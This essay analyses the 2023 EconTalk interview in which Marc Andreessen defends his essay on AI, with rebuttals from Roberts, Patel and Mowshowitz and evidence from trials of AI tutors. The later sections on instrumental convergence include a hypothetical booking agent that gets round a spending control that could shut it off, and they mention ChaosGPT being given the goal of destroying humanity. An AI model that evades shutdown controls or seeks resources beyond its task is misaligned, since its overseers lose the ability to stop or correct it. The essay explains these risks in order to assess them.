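# Russ Roberts's 2023 EconTalk interview with Marc Andreessen on "Why AI Will Save the World"

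## The essay and the case Andreessen brought to EconTalk

On 10 July 2023 the economics podcast EconTalk released an 80-minute interview with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen about his essay on artificial intelligence from the previous month. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that AI will improve nearly everything people care about, and that anyone who expects it to wipe out humanity has misunderstood what kind of thing it is. The host, Russ Roberts, shared much of his enthusiasm for markets and new technology but was less sure what to make of extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans.

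EconTalk belongs to the Library of Economics and Liberty, and its archive goes back to 2006. Roberts holds posts at Shalem College in Jerusalem and at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. He follows the tradition of Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed how much of a society's knowledge is held by individuals and can't be collected by a planner. By the summer of 2023 he was making a run of programmes about AI that he kept expecting to end. In EconTalk (2023), an interview with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded on 27 June, he named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Erik Hoel as the early guests who had worried most about extinction, and Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen as the more optimistic ones. He also mentioned that he had recently interviewed Andreessen, so that interview must have taken place before 27 June. Andreessen had been a guest before. In April 2022, according to the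 forum post *A Conversation with Marc Andreessen*, he and Roberts discussed the "slow" sectors of the economy, such as health care, education and government.

Andreessen created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm known as a16z, as Shin (2023) recounted in *Fortune*. He has a financial interest in the question he discussed with Roberts. His firm backs AI start-ups, and he ends the essay by promising to fund as many AI engineers as he can. He was also an early investor in Facebook and sat on the board of its parent company, Meta, as Confino (2023) noted in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*. These interests are relevant to his argument that readers should discount people who profit from the opposite conclusion, though they don't make his arguments wrong. He has since joined the President's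 Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS.

a16z published the essay on its website on 6 June 2023. It runs to nearly 7,000 words, by the count of Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*. Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported. The timing fits. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before Congress, several technology executives had called for regulation of their own industry, and a senator had introduced a bill to create a federal AI agency.

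### The premise about intelligence

Andreessen's positive case for AI starts with human intelligence. He calls it the best-validated conclusion in social science that intelligence improves a very broad range of life outcomes, including school results, job performance, income, health, longevity, creativity, parenting and skill at resolving conflicts. He also credits intelligence with the progress of civilisation, saying that people used it to build science, medicine, energy, transport and art, which raised the standard of living about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years. He argues that AI extends human intelligence and so should produce more of these gains.

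He predicts that this extension will give every child a tutor with unlimited patience and knowledge, every adult an assistant who is also a coach and adviser, and scientists, doctors, engineers and artists collaborators. Andreessen thinks the help to leaders may matter most, since one better decision by a chief executive or an official affects everyone under them. Likewise, he expects generals to shed less blood when they have better advice. He also expects faster productivity growth and new medicines. AI will make life kinder too, he says, linking to a May 2023 news report that chatbots had shown more empathy than doctors in answering patients' questions. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that he built on these claims in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto that October.

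The show notes to EconTalk's *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) lead with the same premise. They summarise his thesis as saying that the ability to understand, synthesise and generate knowledge improves outcomes in every human activity, and that AI will make everything better if people just get out of the way.

Andreessen refers to thousands of studies and names none, but the general finding that measured intelligence goes along with better life outcomes is mainstream. His next step is weaker, because studies of this kind compare people who differ in intelligence and do not measure what happens when someone of given intelligence gets a clever assistant. The assistant might bring similar benefits, and Andreessen's case depends on that, but he argues for it by analogy. The literary critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay line by line, objected that human intelligence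 also produced weapons, and that any faculty looks good if you list only its successes. A tool that amplifies intelligence amplifies whatever people use intelligence for, which Andreessen eventually accepts under the heading of misuse.

### Moral panic, Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen has to explain why so many people fear AI if its prospects are so good. His first answer is moral panic, a wave of public fear that greatly exaggerates a threat. He writes that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set one off, and he refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, which collects old alarms about new inventions. He adds that some technologies have done real harm, so a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. In his view, panic inflates what may be a reasonable concern until people can no longer deal with the serious ones.

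The archive of failed warnings is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive. The archive can show that warnings are often wrong, but not what share of them are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that proved right.

His second answer draws on what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Baptists and bootleggers", an alliance between people who want a rule for moral reasons and people who profit from it. Andreessen uses the example of Prohibition in the 1920s. Devout Christians wanted alcohol banned because they believed it was destroying society, and criminals made fortunes selling it after the ban. In AI, the Baptists sincerely believe the technology threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shut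 out start-ups and free competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act as proof. Congress passed it in 2010 to tame banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks then grew much larger.

Andreessen was blunter that summer on his firm's podcast, Bio Eats World, saying that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", with so much paperwork that only firms with large legal teams could take part. He added that their lobbying also targeted open-source AI, whose code anyone may download and alter. A spokesperson for his firm declined to tell Confino which big companies he meant. Confino thought the Dodd-Frank comparison broadly fair, since the same giants still dominate Wall Street, but noted that the banking trouble of 2023 started at regional banks.

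The theory is useful as a warning about how rules get written, but it is little help in judging whether a given rule is good. Andreessen concedes this, writing that Baptists can be right and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He is less careful about whom he calls a bootlegger. He says anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably one, and one of his links for this leads to a Stanford project. Jacobs followed the link and found researchers already on Stanford's payroll who had studied AI's possible benefits and dangers and reported many benefits and some causes for concern. Jacobs also pointed out that Andreessen never applies the test to himself, although he gets richer the more AI succeeds.

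### Why he thinks AI will not kill us

Andreessen then discusses five feared harms, starting with extinction. He traces that fear to old stories, from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films, and gives a four-step argument.

1. AI is mathematics and computer code. People build it, own it, use it and control it.
2. Animals and humans have drives because billions of years of evolution primed them to compete for survival. AI has no such history and is not alive.
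3. So AI has no wants or goals, and in particular no motive to kill anyone. To suppose that it will grow a mind and choose to do so is "a superstitious handwave".
4. Those who insist otherwise offer nothing to test. They do not say what would falsify their belief, or how anyone would know that the danger was near.

According to Roberts, Andreessen also relied on the second step in the interview. In Roberts's summary to Mowshowitz on 27 June, Andreessen argued that human brains evolved and AI did not, so AI is a different kind of intelligence and nothing to be scared of.

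Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, the mistake of crediting a thing with a property that things of its kind cannot have, and he compares AI to a toaster. This claim is much stronger than "extinction is unlikely", because if he is right, the probability of an AI deciding to kill is zero. If any step in his argument fails, that probability has to be estimated, and he gives no estimate. The argument depends mostly on the step from "not alive" to "no goals". Critics reject that step, arguing that a machine can pursue a goal without being alive.

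The fourth step is a complaint about method. Andreessen says that believers in killer AI use the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe, to justify extreme measures. These range from a ban on development to air strikes on data centres, and the only justification is that he cannot prove catastrophe won't happen. It is fair to demand more than that from people who want sweeping restrictions. But Andreessen names no observation that would count against his own claim that AI can never have goals, and the most drastic proposals he cites come from the far end of the debate. One of his links is to an article by Yudkowsky, whom Jacobs, also critical of AI, described as about as extreme as its critics get.

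Andreessen calls the position unscientific, then offers three explanations for why people hold it. The first is that some AI builders exaggerate the danger to advertise the importance of their work, much as John von Neumann suspected Robert Oppenheimer of confessing guilt to claim credit for the sin. The second is that others earn their living as safety experts and are "paid to be doomers". The third is that concern about AI risk has become a cult. Andreessen quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming upheaval that will transform society and vindicate a devoted few, and inserts AI into it phrase by phrase, with the arrival of AI as the upheaval and AI bans as the purified world afterwards. He made a similar charge in the interview. Roberts recalls that he called the worriers members of an apocalyptic cult, or something close to that.

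The resemblance may be real, and it could explain why some believers sound so certain. But it is not evidence for or against their view, because a prediction of disaster takes the same form whether or not it is correct.

### Society, jobs and inequality

The second feared harm is that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen treats this as a question of who controls speech, drawing on his years close to social media. He grants that every country bans some content and that no platform can do without limits. But he argues that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, governments and pressure groups demand that it remove more, and he expects them to do the same with what AI systems may write. He says that people worried about social harms speak of "alignment", while those who fear extinction speak of "safety". He is mistaken about this usage,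 because researchers worried about extinction had long used "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend.

This part of the essay also contains its largest claim about AI's power. Andreessen writes that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world" and that the rules it runs under may matter more than anything ever has. He wants readers to fear the people who write those rules, but someone could agree with him and still worry about the control layer itself.

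Andreessen has the most economics to draw on when he discusses jobs. He argues that people who expect mass unemployment commit the lump of labour fallacy, which assumes that there is a fixed amount of work and that any work a machine does is lost to a person. In his account, a machine that raises productivity lowers prices, so customers have money left to spend on other things, and that spending creates new industries and jobs. Wages also rise, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete for them. His historical evidence is that by late 2019, after scares over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, there were more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

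He also considers what would happen if AI could do all existing work. He argues that prices would fall towards zero, spending power would soar, and entrepreneurs would invent new products and hire people as well as AI to make them. If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. The claims about prices and spending power follow well enough, but the claim about hiring assumes that there will always be some work for which employers would rather pay a person than a machine. The lump of labour fallacy doesn't settle that, because even if the amount of work is unlimited, machines could do each new task for less than a person can live on.

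The fourth concern is that AI will increase inequality because its owners will take all the gains. Andreessen regards this as Marx's old error. He argues that an owner makes the most money by selling to the largest possible market, so prices fall until everyone can afford the product, and customers end up with most of the value. He cites Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and moved towards cheaper models, and the AI chatbots that Microsoft and Google were already giving away. He blames inequality on the sectors that resist technology, namely housing, education and health care, where he says government intervention keeps new methods out. This is a good argument that people will get to use AI, but it does less to answer the worry about wealth, since he also notes that selling cars to the mass market made Elon Musk the richest man in the world.

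### Misuse, China and the plan

Andreessen fully accepts the fifth harm, that AI will let thieves, terrorists and enemy states do more damage, but he denies that restricting the technology would help. He argues that plutonium is scarce and a state can guard it, whereas anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and public code, and a government would have to watch every computer on earth to stop them.

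Andreessen proposes two remedies for harmful uses of AI. The first is legal. Hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, so the police should enforce those laws, and legislators can ban any harmful use that is still legal. The second is to give defenders the same tools as attackers. To counter faked videos, for instance, he suggests cryptographic signatures that let people prove a recording is genuine. This approach works best when an attack is small enough to survive and punish. Prosecution comes too late for a bioweapon, so protection depends almost entirely on defenders keeping pace, and the only reason Andreessen gives to think they will is that many clever people are working on the problem.

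After the five harms, Andreessen adds a danger of his own that he ranks above the others, China winning global dominance in AI. He says that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad through 5G networks, development loans and consumer apps. He recommends Ronald Reagan's strategy for the Cold War, "We win, they lose." On this view, each year of delay in the West would postpone AI's benefits and could also hand the lead to a government that he believes will use it for repression.

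Andreessen closes with a plan in five parts:

- Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, but governments should not shield them from competition.
- Start-ups should have the same freedom, with neither protected giants above them nor government help.
- Open-source AI should spread with no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments and companies should work together to use AI for defence against misuse, and against wider problems such as disease and malnutrition.
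- The private sector, scientists and governments of the West should together drive their AI to global dominance, "including ultimately inside China itself".

The third and fifth parts conflict. A Chinese laboratory can download anything an American company publishes openly on the day it appears, so putting no barriers on open source gives away some of the lead that the West is supposed to win. Andreessen does not discuss this conflict. He could reply that the knowledge will leak anyway, as he says about misuse, but then it is harder to see how either side could hold a lasting lead.

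## Where Roberts pushed back and where he did not

Roberts most doubted Andreessen's premise that more intelligence makes life better. Andreessen's plan makes sense only if that premise is true, and he stated it on the programme without qualification: "in human affairs, intelligence makes everything better". A blogger at Economist Writing Every Day, who quoted the line for a reading group in *Discuss AI Boom with Joy on May 12*, found it hard to disagree and asked who would want less intelligence.

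Roberts explained his doubt in his June conversation with Mowshowitz. He agreed that some intelligence is better than none, but he thought a great deal of it has a "very mixed record" in human affairs.

Andreessen and Roberts were partly talking about different things. The studies Andreessen cited are about how individuals fare, while Roberts was thinking about what happens when very clever people try to run things for everyone else. Someone could accept all of those studies and still share Roberts's doubt about that.

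### Why more intelligence might not help

Roberts drew his reasons from three economists. Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a mechanic can hear that an engine is about to fail, though neither could write it all down. Market prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers around the world use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine. A planner trying to do the same job by command would lack the necessary facts, no matter how clever the planner was.

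Adam Smith's "man of system", from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, makes a different mistake. He thinks he can arrange the members of a society like pieces on a chessboard, forgetting that people move on their own. They dodge his rules or follow them in ways he didn't expect. High intelligence may make this worse, because a clever planner is more confident in the plan and better at explaining away its failures.

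Thomas Sowell said that there are no solutions, only trade-offs. A city that preserves its old streets gets fewer new homes. A very intelligent adviser could work out how many fewer, but residents who want different things would still disagree about whether the streets were worth it.

Andreessen accepts more of this than his premise suggests. Ten days after the essay appeared, Andreessen and Casado (2023) argued in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* for letting the free market decide AI's future. Hayek gave one of the best-known reasons for leaving such decisions to markets, which is that any single mind can know very little. Andreessen also told Roberts something that could serve as an example of Hayek's point, that "lots of work happening" in AI never appears in papers, so his firm talks to the practitioners.

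Mowshowitz's side of the debate replies that Hayek described the limits of human planners, which AI need not share. A minister reads a few summaries a day, but an AI system could run as millions of copies, each dealing with a different shopkeeper or mechanic and pooling the results, so the knowledge would no longer have to stay dispersed. It could also respond to prices as well as anyone. This reply weakens Hayek's point a good deal, since the mechanic may not be able to describe what he hears, but a microphone could pick it up. It weakens Sowell's point much less, because people would still want different things however much information the AI had.

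Roberts's argument is also less reassuring about extinction than about central planning. If Hayek is right, even a very intelligent machine would be bad at running an economy for everyone's benefit. It might still be good at causing harm, because wrecking a power grid takes much less local knowledge than supplying a country with bread. So the argument weakens the case for Andreessen's optimism more than the case for Mowshowitz's fears.

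Roberts also worried that human skills would atrophy and that people would accept convenient tools that make their lives worse. Neither worry is among the five harms that Andreessen answers. The second is unusual for an economist who likes markets, since economists usually assume that people who choose a product are better off with it. It makes most sense when the convenience is immediate and the harm comes later. For example, a student who asks a chatbot for the answer saves twenty minutes that evening but is less prepared for the exam.

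Some evidence supports this. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without GPT-4. A version that offered only tutor-style guidance avoided this harm.

### A tutor for every child

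Researchers can test one part of Andreessen's case, his promise of an infinitely patient tutor for every child. They need randomised trials because an instructor's choices about AI depend on the instructor, the institution and the course (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). Three such trials reported in 2026 had quite different results.

The best result of the three came from Sierra Leone, where Google and an organisation called Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot. Ghahramani (2026) announced the result for Google DeepMind in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools, according to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of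 the classes to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on material their teacher had prepared, and the teacher then led a class discussion.

Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress in low- and middle-income countries, which sounds impressive partly because pupils there usually progress slowly. Pupils who started ahead gained more, with each extra standard deviation of earlier maths skill adding 0.195 to the effect. This implies that a pupil one standard deviation below average gained very little.

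Google and Fab AI write that the teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini's, and that the trial was not a technological fix. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so the result reflects the combined effect of the devices, pair work, lesson plans and AI.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial, over two school years, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in daily remedial maths sessions. The platform included an AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives questions and hints but not answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which included other maths software but no AI tutor.

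The programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low note that this is similar to what Khan Academy practice achieves without AI. Human tutoring programmes average roughly 0.3, but the intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year, compared with about $15 for this one.

The pupils' messages suggest that the AI added so little because pupils made little use of it. Although 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leaders acknowledged that for most students the tutor had been "a non-event", and in 2026 they redesigned the platform so that the tutor starts automatically during practice.

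An AI tutor seems to have harmed students at a large American public university. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors and reported it in October in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimate was a drop of 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Students' activity on the university's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated academic losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to go to college.

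Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have reduced students' engagement with existing learning activities. Lower activity on a course website may be harmless, since a student might ask the tutor for something they would otherwise have looked up there. The lower grades are harder to dismiss, but with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could noticeably shift the estimate. If the result holds up, it is the closest these trials come to Roberts's convenient tool that leaves people worse off.

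*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) is evidence that AI tutors can work at universities. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and maths classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes either to start using AI tools designed by their own instructors or to wait a term. Students whose classes had the tools learned more, as measured by assessments taken without AI.

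The difference does not seem to come from how well the AI can teach. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI with human tutors for the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school. Both saw each student's earlier mistakes but not the final test questions, and students learned about equally well from either. The school and university trials varied more in how adults had organized students' use of the AI. In a smaller experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026) found the most encouraging results on a delayed test when they built the AI into a routine that made pupils master each exercise, though those gains were only marginally significant.

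This gives Roberts's Hayekian argument some support. The teachers in Sierra Leone and the instructors at the 19 universities decided what the AI should do using knowledge of their own classes that its makers did not have. The support is only suggestive, because neither trial compared a tool adapted by teachers with the unadapted version.

The trials are weaker evidence on the larger dispute. They measured grades and test scores over two years at most, whereas Andreessen predicts better lives for people who grow up with an AI tutor, which nobody can have evidence for yet. They also don't test Roberts's claim about a great deal of intelligence, since a maths tutor has no power over anyone. They are relevant to Andreessen's argument by analogy that because being intelligent benefits people, having an intelligent assistant does too. A pupil can have a capable assistant and learn nothing extra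 from it. Better models may help pupils learn more, particularly if pupils find them easier to talk to, but the Tennessee pupils' main problem was that they didn't ask for help.

### The charge Roberts let pass

Andreessen likened people who fear extinction from AI to an apocalyptic cult. When Roberts later interviewed Mowshowitz, he called this "effectively an ad hominem argument" and apologised for not having pushed back harder. The Andreessen episode had not yet aired, so listener complaints could not have prompted the apology. EconTalk released the Mowshowitz interview on 7 August, four weeks after the Andreessen episode.

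An ad hominem argument attacks the person who holds a view instead of the view. It is a fallacy when the person has given reasons that others can check. If a cult member calculates that a bridge will collapse, an engineer can check the calculation, and the person's membership in a cult doesn't affect whether it is right. Andreessen does have a substantive argument, that machines cannot have goals, but the cult charge doesn't make it any stronger.

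It's fair to consider people's motives and loyalties when they ask others to take their word for something. Courts let lawyers ask who is paying an expert witness because the jury can't redo the expert's work. Most people are in the jury's position with AI and have to rely partly on what experts believe, so it matters how the experts came to believe it. If a hundred people share a fear because they all read the same blogs and would lose friends if they disagreed, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one person's opinion.

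That is the best case for bringing up cults, but it would require evidence about how the people who fear extinction formed their views, and Andreessen offers only a resemblance to a Wikipedia definition. He would also have to account for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did pioneering work on the methods behind modern AI long before they warned about it. Both signed a public statement on extinction risk a week before his essay appeared.

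The same standard applies to Andreessen. Listeners can assess his argument about prices and wages without knowing about his investments. But when he says that his firm hears about unpublished work from practitioners, they can only take his word for what it hears, and his financial interest is a good reason for caution. Google also had an interest in the Sierra Leone trial, since it was testing its own product. That doesn't make the result false, but it is a reason to look for safeguards. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, which wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

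When he spoke to Mowshowitz, Roberts was more worried about AI than he had been a year earlier, but he wasn't scared. Neither Andreessen nor the guests who feared extinction had convinced him.

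## Whether an AI must have evolved to have dangerous goals

Andreessen conflates three claims when he argues that AI has no goals because it did not evolve. The weakest is that AI has no desires of its own. A stronger claim is that AI will not act as if it had goals, and the strongest is that AI could not endanger us.

A chess program can act towards a goal without having desires. Hardly anyone thinks it cares about winning, but it defends its queen, and a player who assumes it won't will lose. It is goal-directed, meaning that it selects actions because they bring about some outcome, whether or not it is alive or conscious. Even a system that isn't goal-directed, such as a nuclear reactor, can kill people.

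Even if Andreessen is right that AI wants nothing, that doesn't show it is safe. One critic in the forum thread *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World* complained that Andreessen goes straight from AI having no intentions to there being no extinction risk to consider. Andreessen also holds a stronger view about AI's behaviour, and on another podcast, The Jordan Harbinger Show, he discussed his view that AI won't become autonomous.

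### Patel's rebuttal

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in the year, published *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* on 13 June 2023, a week after the essay. He agreed with much of it. He thought that people grossly overstated the dangers of misinformation and inequality, that naive regulation of AI would probably do more harm than good, and that it would be really bad for China to outpace America. He also expected great abundance if researchers solved alignment. But he disputed Andreessen's confidence that people would stay in control of very capable systems.

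Andreessen had written that people build, own and control AI. Patel called it "obviously false" that you will completely control any system you build. He pointed out that the engineers at Chernobyl did not want a meltdown, and gave the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a second example, though scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. In a closer example from software, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program in 1988 that was supposed to spread quietly between computers, but a design mistake made it overload thousands of them. Accidents like these show that a machine without goals can be dangerous, but not that AI will have goals. A reactor doesn't try to get around the people shutting it down, as an AI with goals might.

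Patel responded to the point that AI is only mathematics and code by saying that a tiger is only a clump of biochemical reactions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar answer at a conference in November 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he asked, "Isn't your brain just math?" and added that by this logic nobody should have feared Hitler. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI is a physical machine and can affect the world once people read its outputs or connect them to other equipment.

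These replies refute the "just math" argument, but they don't address the argument about evolution. Tigers and brains evolved, and Andreessen already agrees that evolved things have drives. The chess program is a better example than the tiger because it acts towards goals and did not evolve.

Patel's stronger argument drew on Andreessen's own predictions. Andreessen expects AI to advise presidents and generals and to help solve problems that no one has yet solved. Patel called this "potentially more powerful than any human" and couldn't see why it would stay under control by default. Andreessen could reply that he was predicting tools that make people more capable, with a person always making the decision. But as the AI is right more often, that person has less reason to overrule it and more trouble noticing when it is wrong.

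Patel also questioned the race with China. He argued that much of the harm from China developing advanced AI first would come from its probable neglect of alignment. If so, an American victory would be worth much less if the United States neglected alignment to win. His premise is doubtful, since a government that prizes political control has strong reasons to want obedient AI. If China did pursue alignment, its lead would still be bad, but because the government would use the technology for repression, as Andreessen argued.

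### What training selects

Mowshowitz answered the evolution argument when Roberts summarised it for him. He had not heard the Andreessen episode, so he may have missed some refinement of the argument. He did know Andreessen's essay, and in *The Dial of Progress*, posted in June 2023, he wrote that its arguments, along with some of Cowen's, seemed "bizarrely poor".

His first point was that training selects behaviour too. Engineers train a language model rather than writing out what it will do. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, have it predict the next word in a large amount of text, and change the numbers a little after each error to improve the next prediction. They can then set the model tasks and strengthen whatever it did on the attempts that scored well, which is called reinforcement learning. Training keeps what raises the score, much as evolution keeps what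 helps an animal reproduce. If planning ahead raises the score, training can produce a planner without any struggle for survival.

People disagree about how far the comparison between natural selection and AI training goes. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist admits that the two differ, but he uses evolution anyway because it is the only known case of a simple selection process producing a general intelligence. Yudkowsky draws a gloomier conclusion from evolution. He expects an AI's goals to drift from what its trainers were rewarding, because evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans ended up wanting other things and inventing contraception.

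The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagreed in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that people grow up with many general values rather than one narrow obsession, and that AI systems can learn from the huge amount of text in which people pursue such values. If Pope is right, the danger is much smaller than Yudkowsky thinks. But Pope's argument doesn't support Andreessen's, because it assumes that AI systems do form something like values and that people can influence which ones.

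Mowshowitz's second point was that people would give AI systems goals whether or not training did. Some were already doing so in the spring of 2023, when programmers were wrapping language models in software that broke a goal into steps and tried to carry them out. Somebody gave one such system, ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that by March 2026 agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction, were growing popular with developers and IT workers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on its owner's computer and acts without waiting for each instruction.

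### How an ordinary task produces sub-goals

Mowshowitz's third point was that most goals are easier to achieve if a system keeps running and gains resources. Systems with very different goals therefore end up with the same sub-goals, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

Suppose a company tells an agent to book flights for 40 conference guests by Friday, and the agent chooses whichever plan it expects to produce the most bookings. The company has an automatic spending control, with a 10% chance of switching the agent off halfway through, when it has booked 20. If the agent leaves the control alone, it can expect 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 bookings. If it first gets round the control, it can expect 40. It therefore does so, although nobody asked it to keep itself running and it feels nothing about being switched off. For the same reason, it would have reason to seek a bigger budget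 if money might run out, and access to the guests' calendars if their dates were uncertain.

The company can fix this by deducting points for interfering with the control. Any penalty worth more than two bookings is enough, provided the company thinks of it beforehand and can tell when the agent has interfered. The sub-goals are also limited. The agent has no reason to stay on after Friday, and it would gain nothing by buying the airline, since there are only forty guests to book. Extinction would require a much larger or open-ended goal, and a system able to overcome everyone who tries to stop it.

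One reader of *The Dial of Progress* rejected this whole line of reasoning in a comment. The reader argued that current AI systems, and most plausible future ones, had no incentive to learn such sub-goals. A system with enough freedom to act could learn them through reinforcement learning, the reader wrote, but that kind of training was "essentially useless for capabilities today". The objection was sensible in 2023, when chatbots learned mainly by predicting text. It is much weaker now, because AI companies have come to rely on reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks on computers.

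### Roberts's vacuum cleaner

Roberts wanted to see both a motive and a capability before he worried about extinction. ChaosGPT had a motive, because its owner gave it the goal of destroying humanity, but it lacked the capability. It ran some web searches and posted a few times on Twitter.

The motive need not involve hatred. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagines an engineer who is about to flood a valley for a hydroelectric plant and finds an anthill there. The ants drown because the engineer is more powerful than they are and wants something else. Tegmark's story addresses the motive Roberts asks for but not how an AI would gain the power to act on it, since the engineer already has the dam.

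Roberts told Mowshowitz that his vacuum cleaner does not aspire to be a driverless car. A machine can get very good at its job without acquiring ambitions beyond it, and most machines have. But a vacuum cleaner can only roll and suck, however good it gets at cleaning carpets. An agent with a web browser, a payment card and the ability to write software can choose among a vast number of actions. Even if it has no ambitions beyond its task, some of the actions that help with the task will be ones its owner never considered. The vacuum cleaner is good evidence about narrow machines, but it is good evidence about agents only to the extent that they resemble narrow machines.

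Roberts considered human misuse the larger worry. Dominik Schlienger of the University of the Arts Helsinki goes further and denies that computers can become autonomous thinkers. In the university's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, he says that the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand, and that humans wrote every line of software code. The claim about code is weak support for his argument, because people write the code that trains a modern AI system but not the billions of numbers that determine what it does.

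Roberts's version of the worry doesn't depend on whether an AI can have dangerous goals without having evolved. Criminals and hostile governments already have motives, so AI only has to supply the capability, which makes misuse the more likely danger in the near future. Worries about misuse and about an AI's own goals overlap once people can give tasks to an agent. If someone misuses an agent by telling it to attack one company's computers, and the agent also attacks a second company because that helps, the harm comes partly from the order and partly from the agent's own choice of means.

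Andreessen now talks enthusiastically about agents. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he discusses coding agents and AI that improves itself, and argues that both utopians and doomers expect change to happen faster than it will because they forget how messy a world of 8 billion people is. This is a better argument than his toaster comparison because it concerns how quickly AI could gain power over people and doesn't assume that AI can't have goals.

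### What anyone could test in advance

Roberts saw a problem with Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis. An experiment could confirm that AI would kill everybody only by letting it happen, and by then it would be too late.

Mowshowitz replied that some of the predictions had already been tested. The prediction of extinction rests on smaller ones that researchers can check with systems too weak to do much damage, such as whether agents pick up sub-goals nobody gave them and whether they interfere when someone tries to switch them off. Engineers assess bridges in the same way, by loading single beams until they break.

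Andreessen's complaint still has some merit. If pessimists take misbehaviour as confirming their fear, and good behaviour as a sign that an AI is hiding its intentions, then nothing an AI does could count against the fear. They can avoid this by predicting how systems that cannot yet hide much will behave, and by worrying less if the predictions fail. Andreessen's own claim that AI has no goals and never will is easier to test, because a single system that clearly acts as if it had goals would count against it.

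### What AI systems did in 2025

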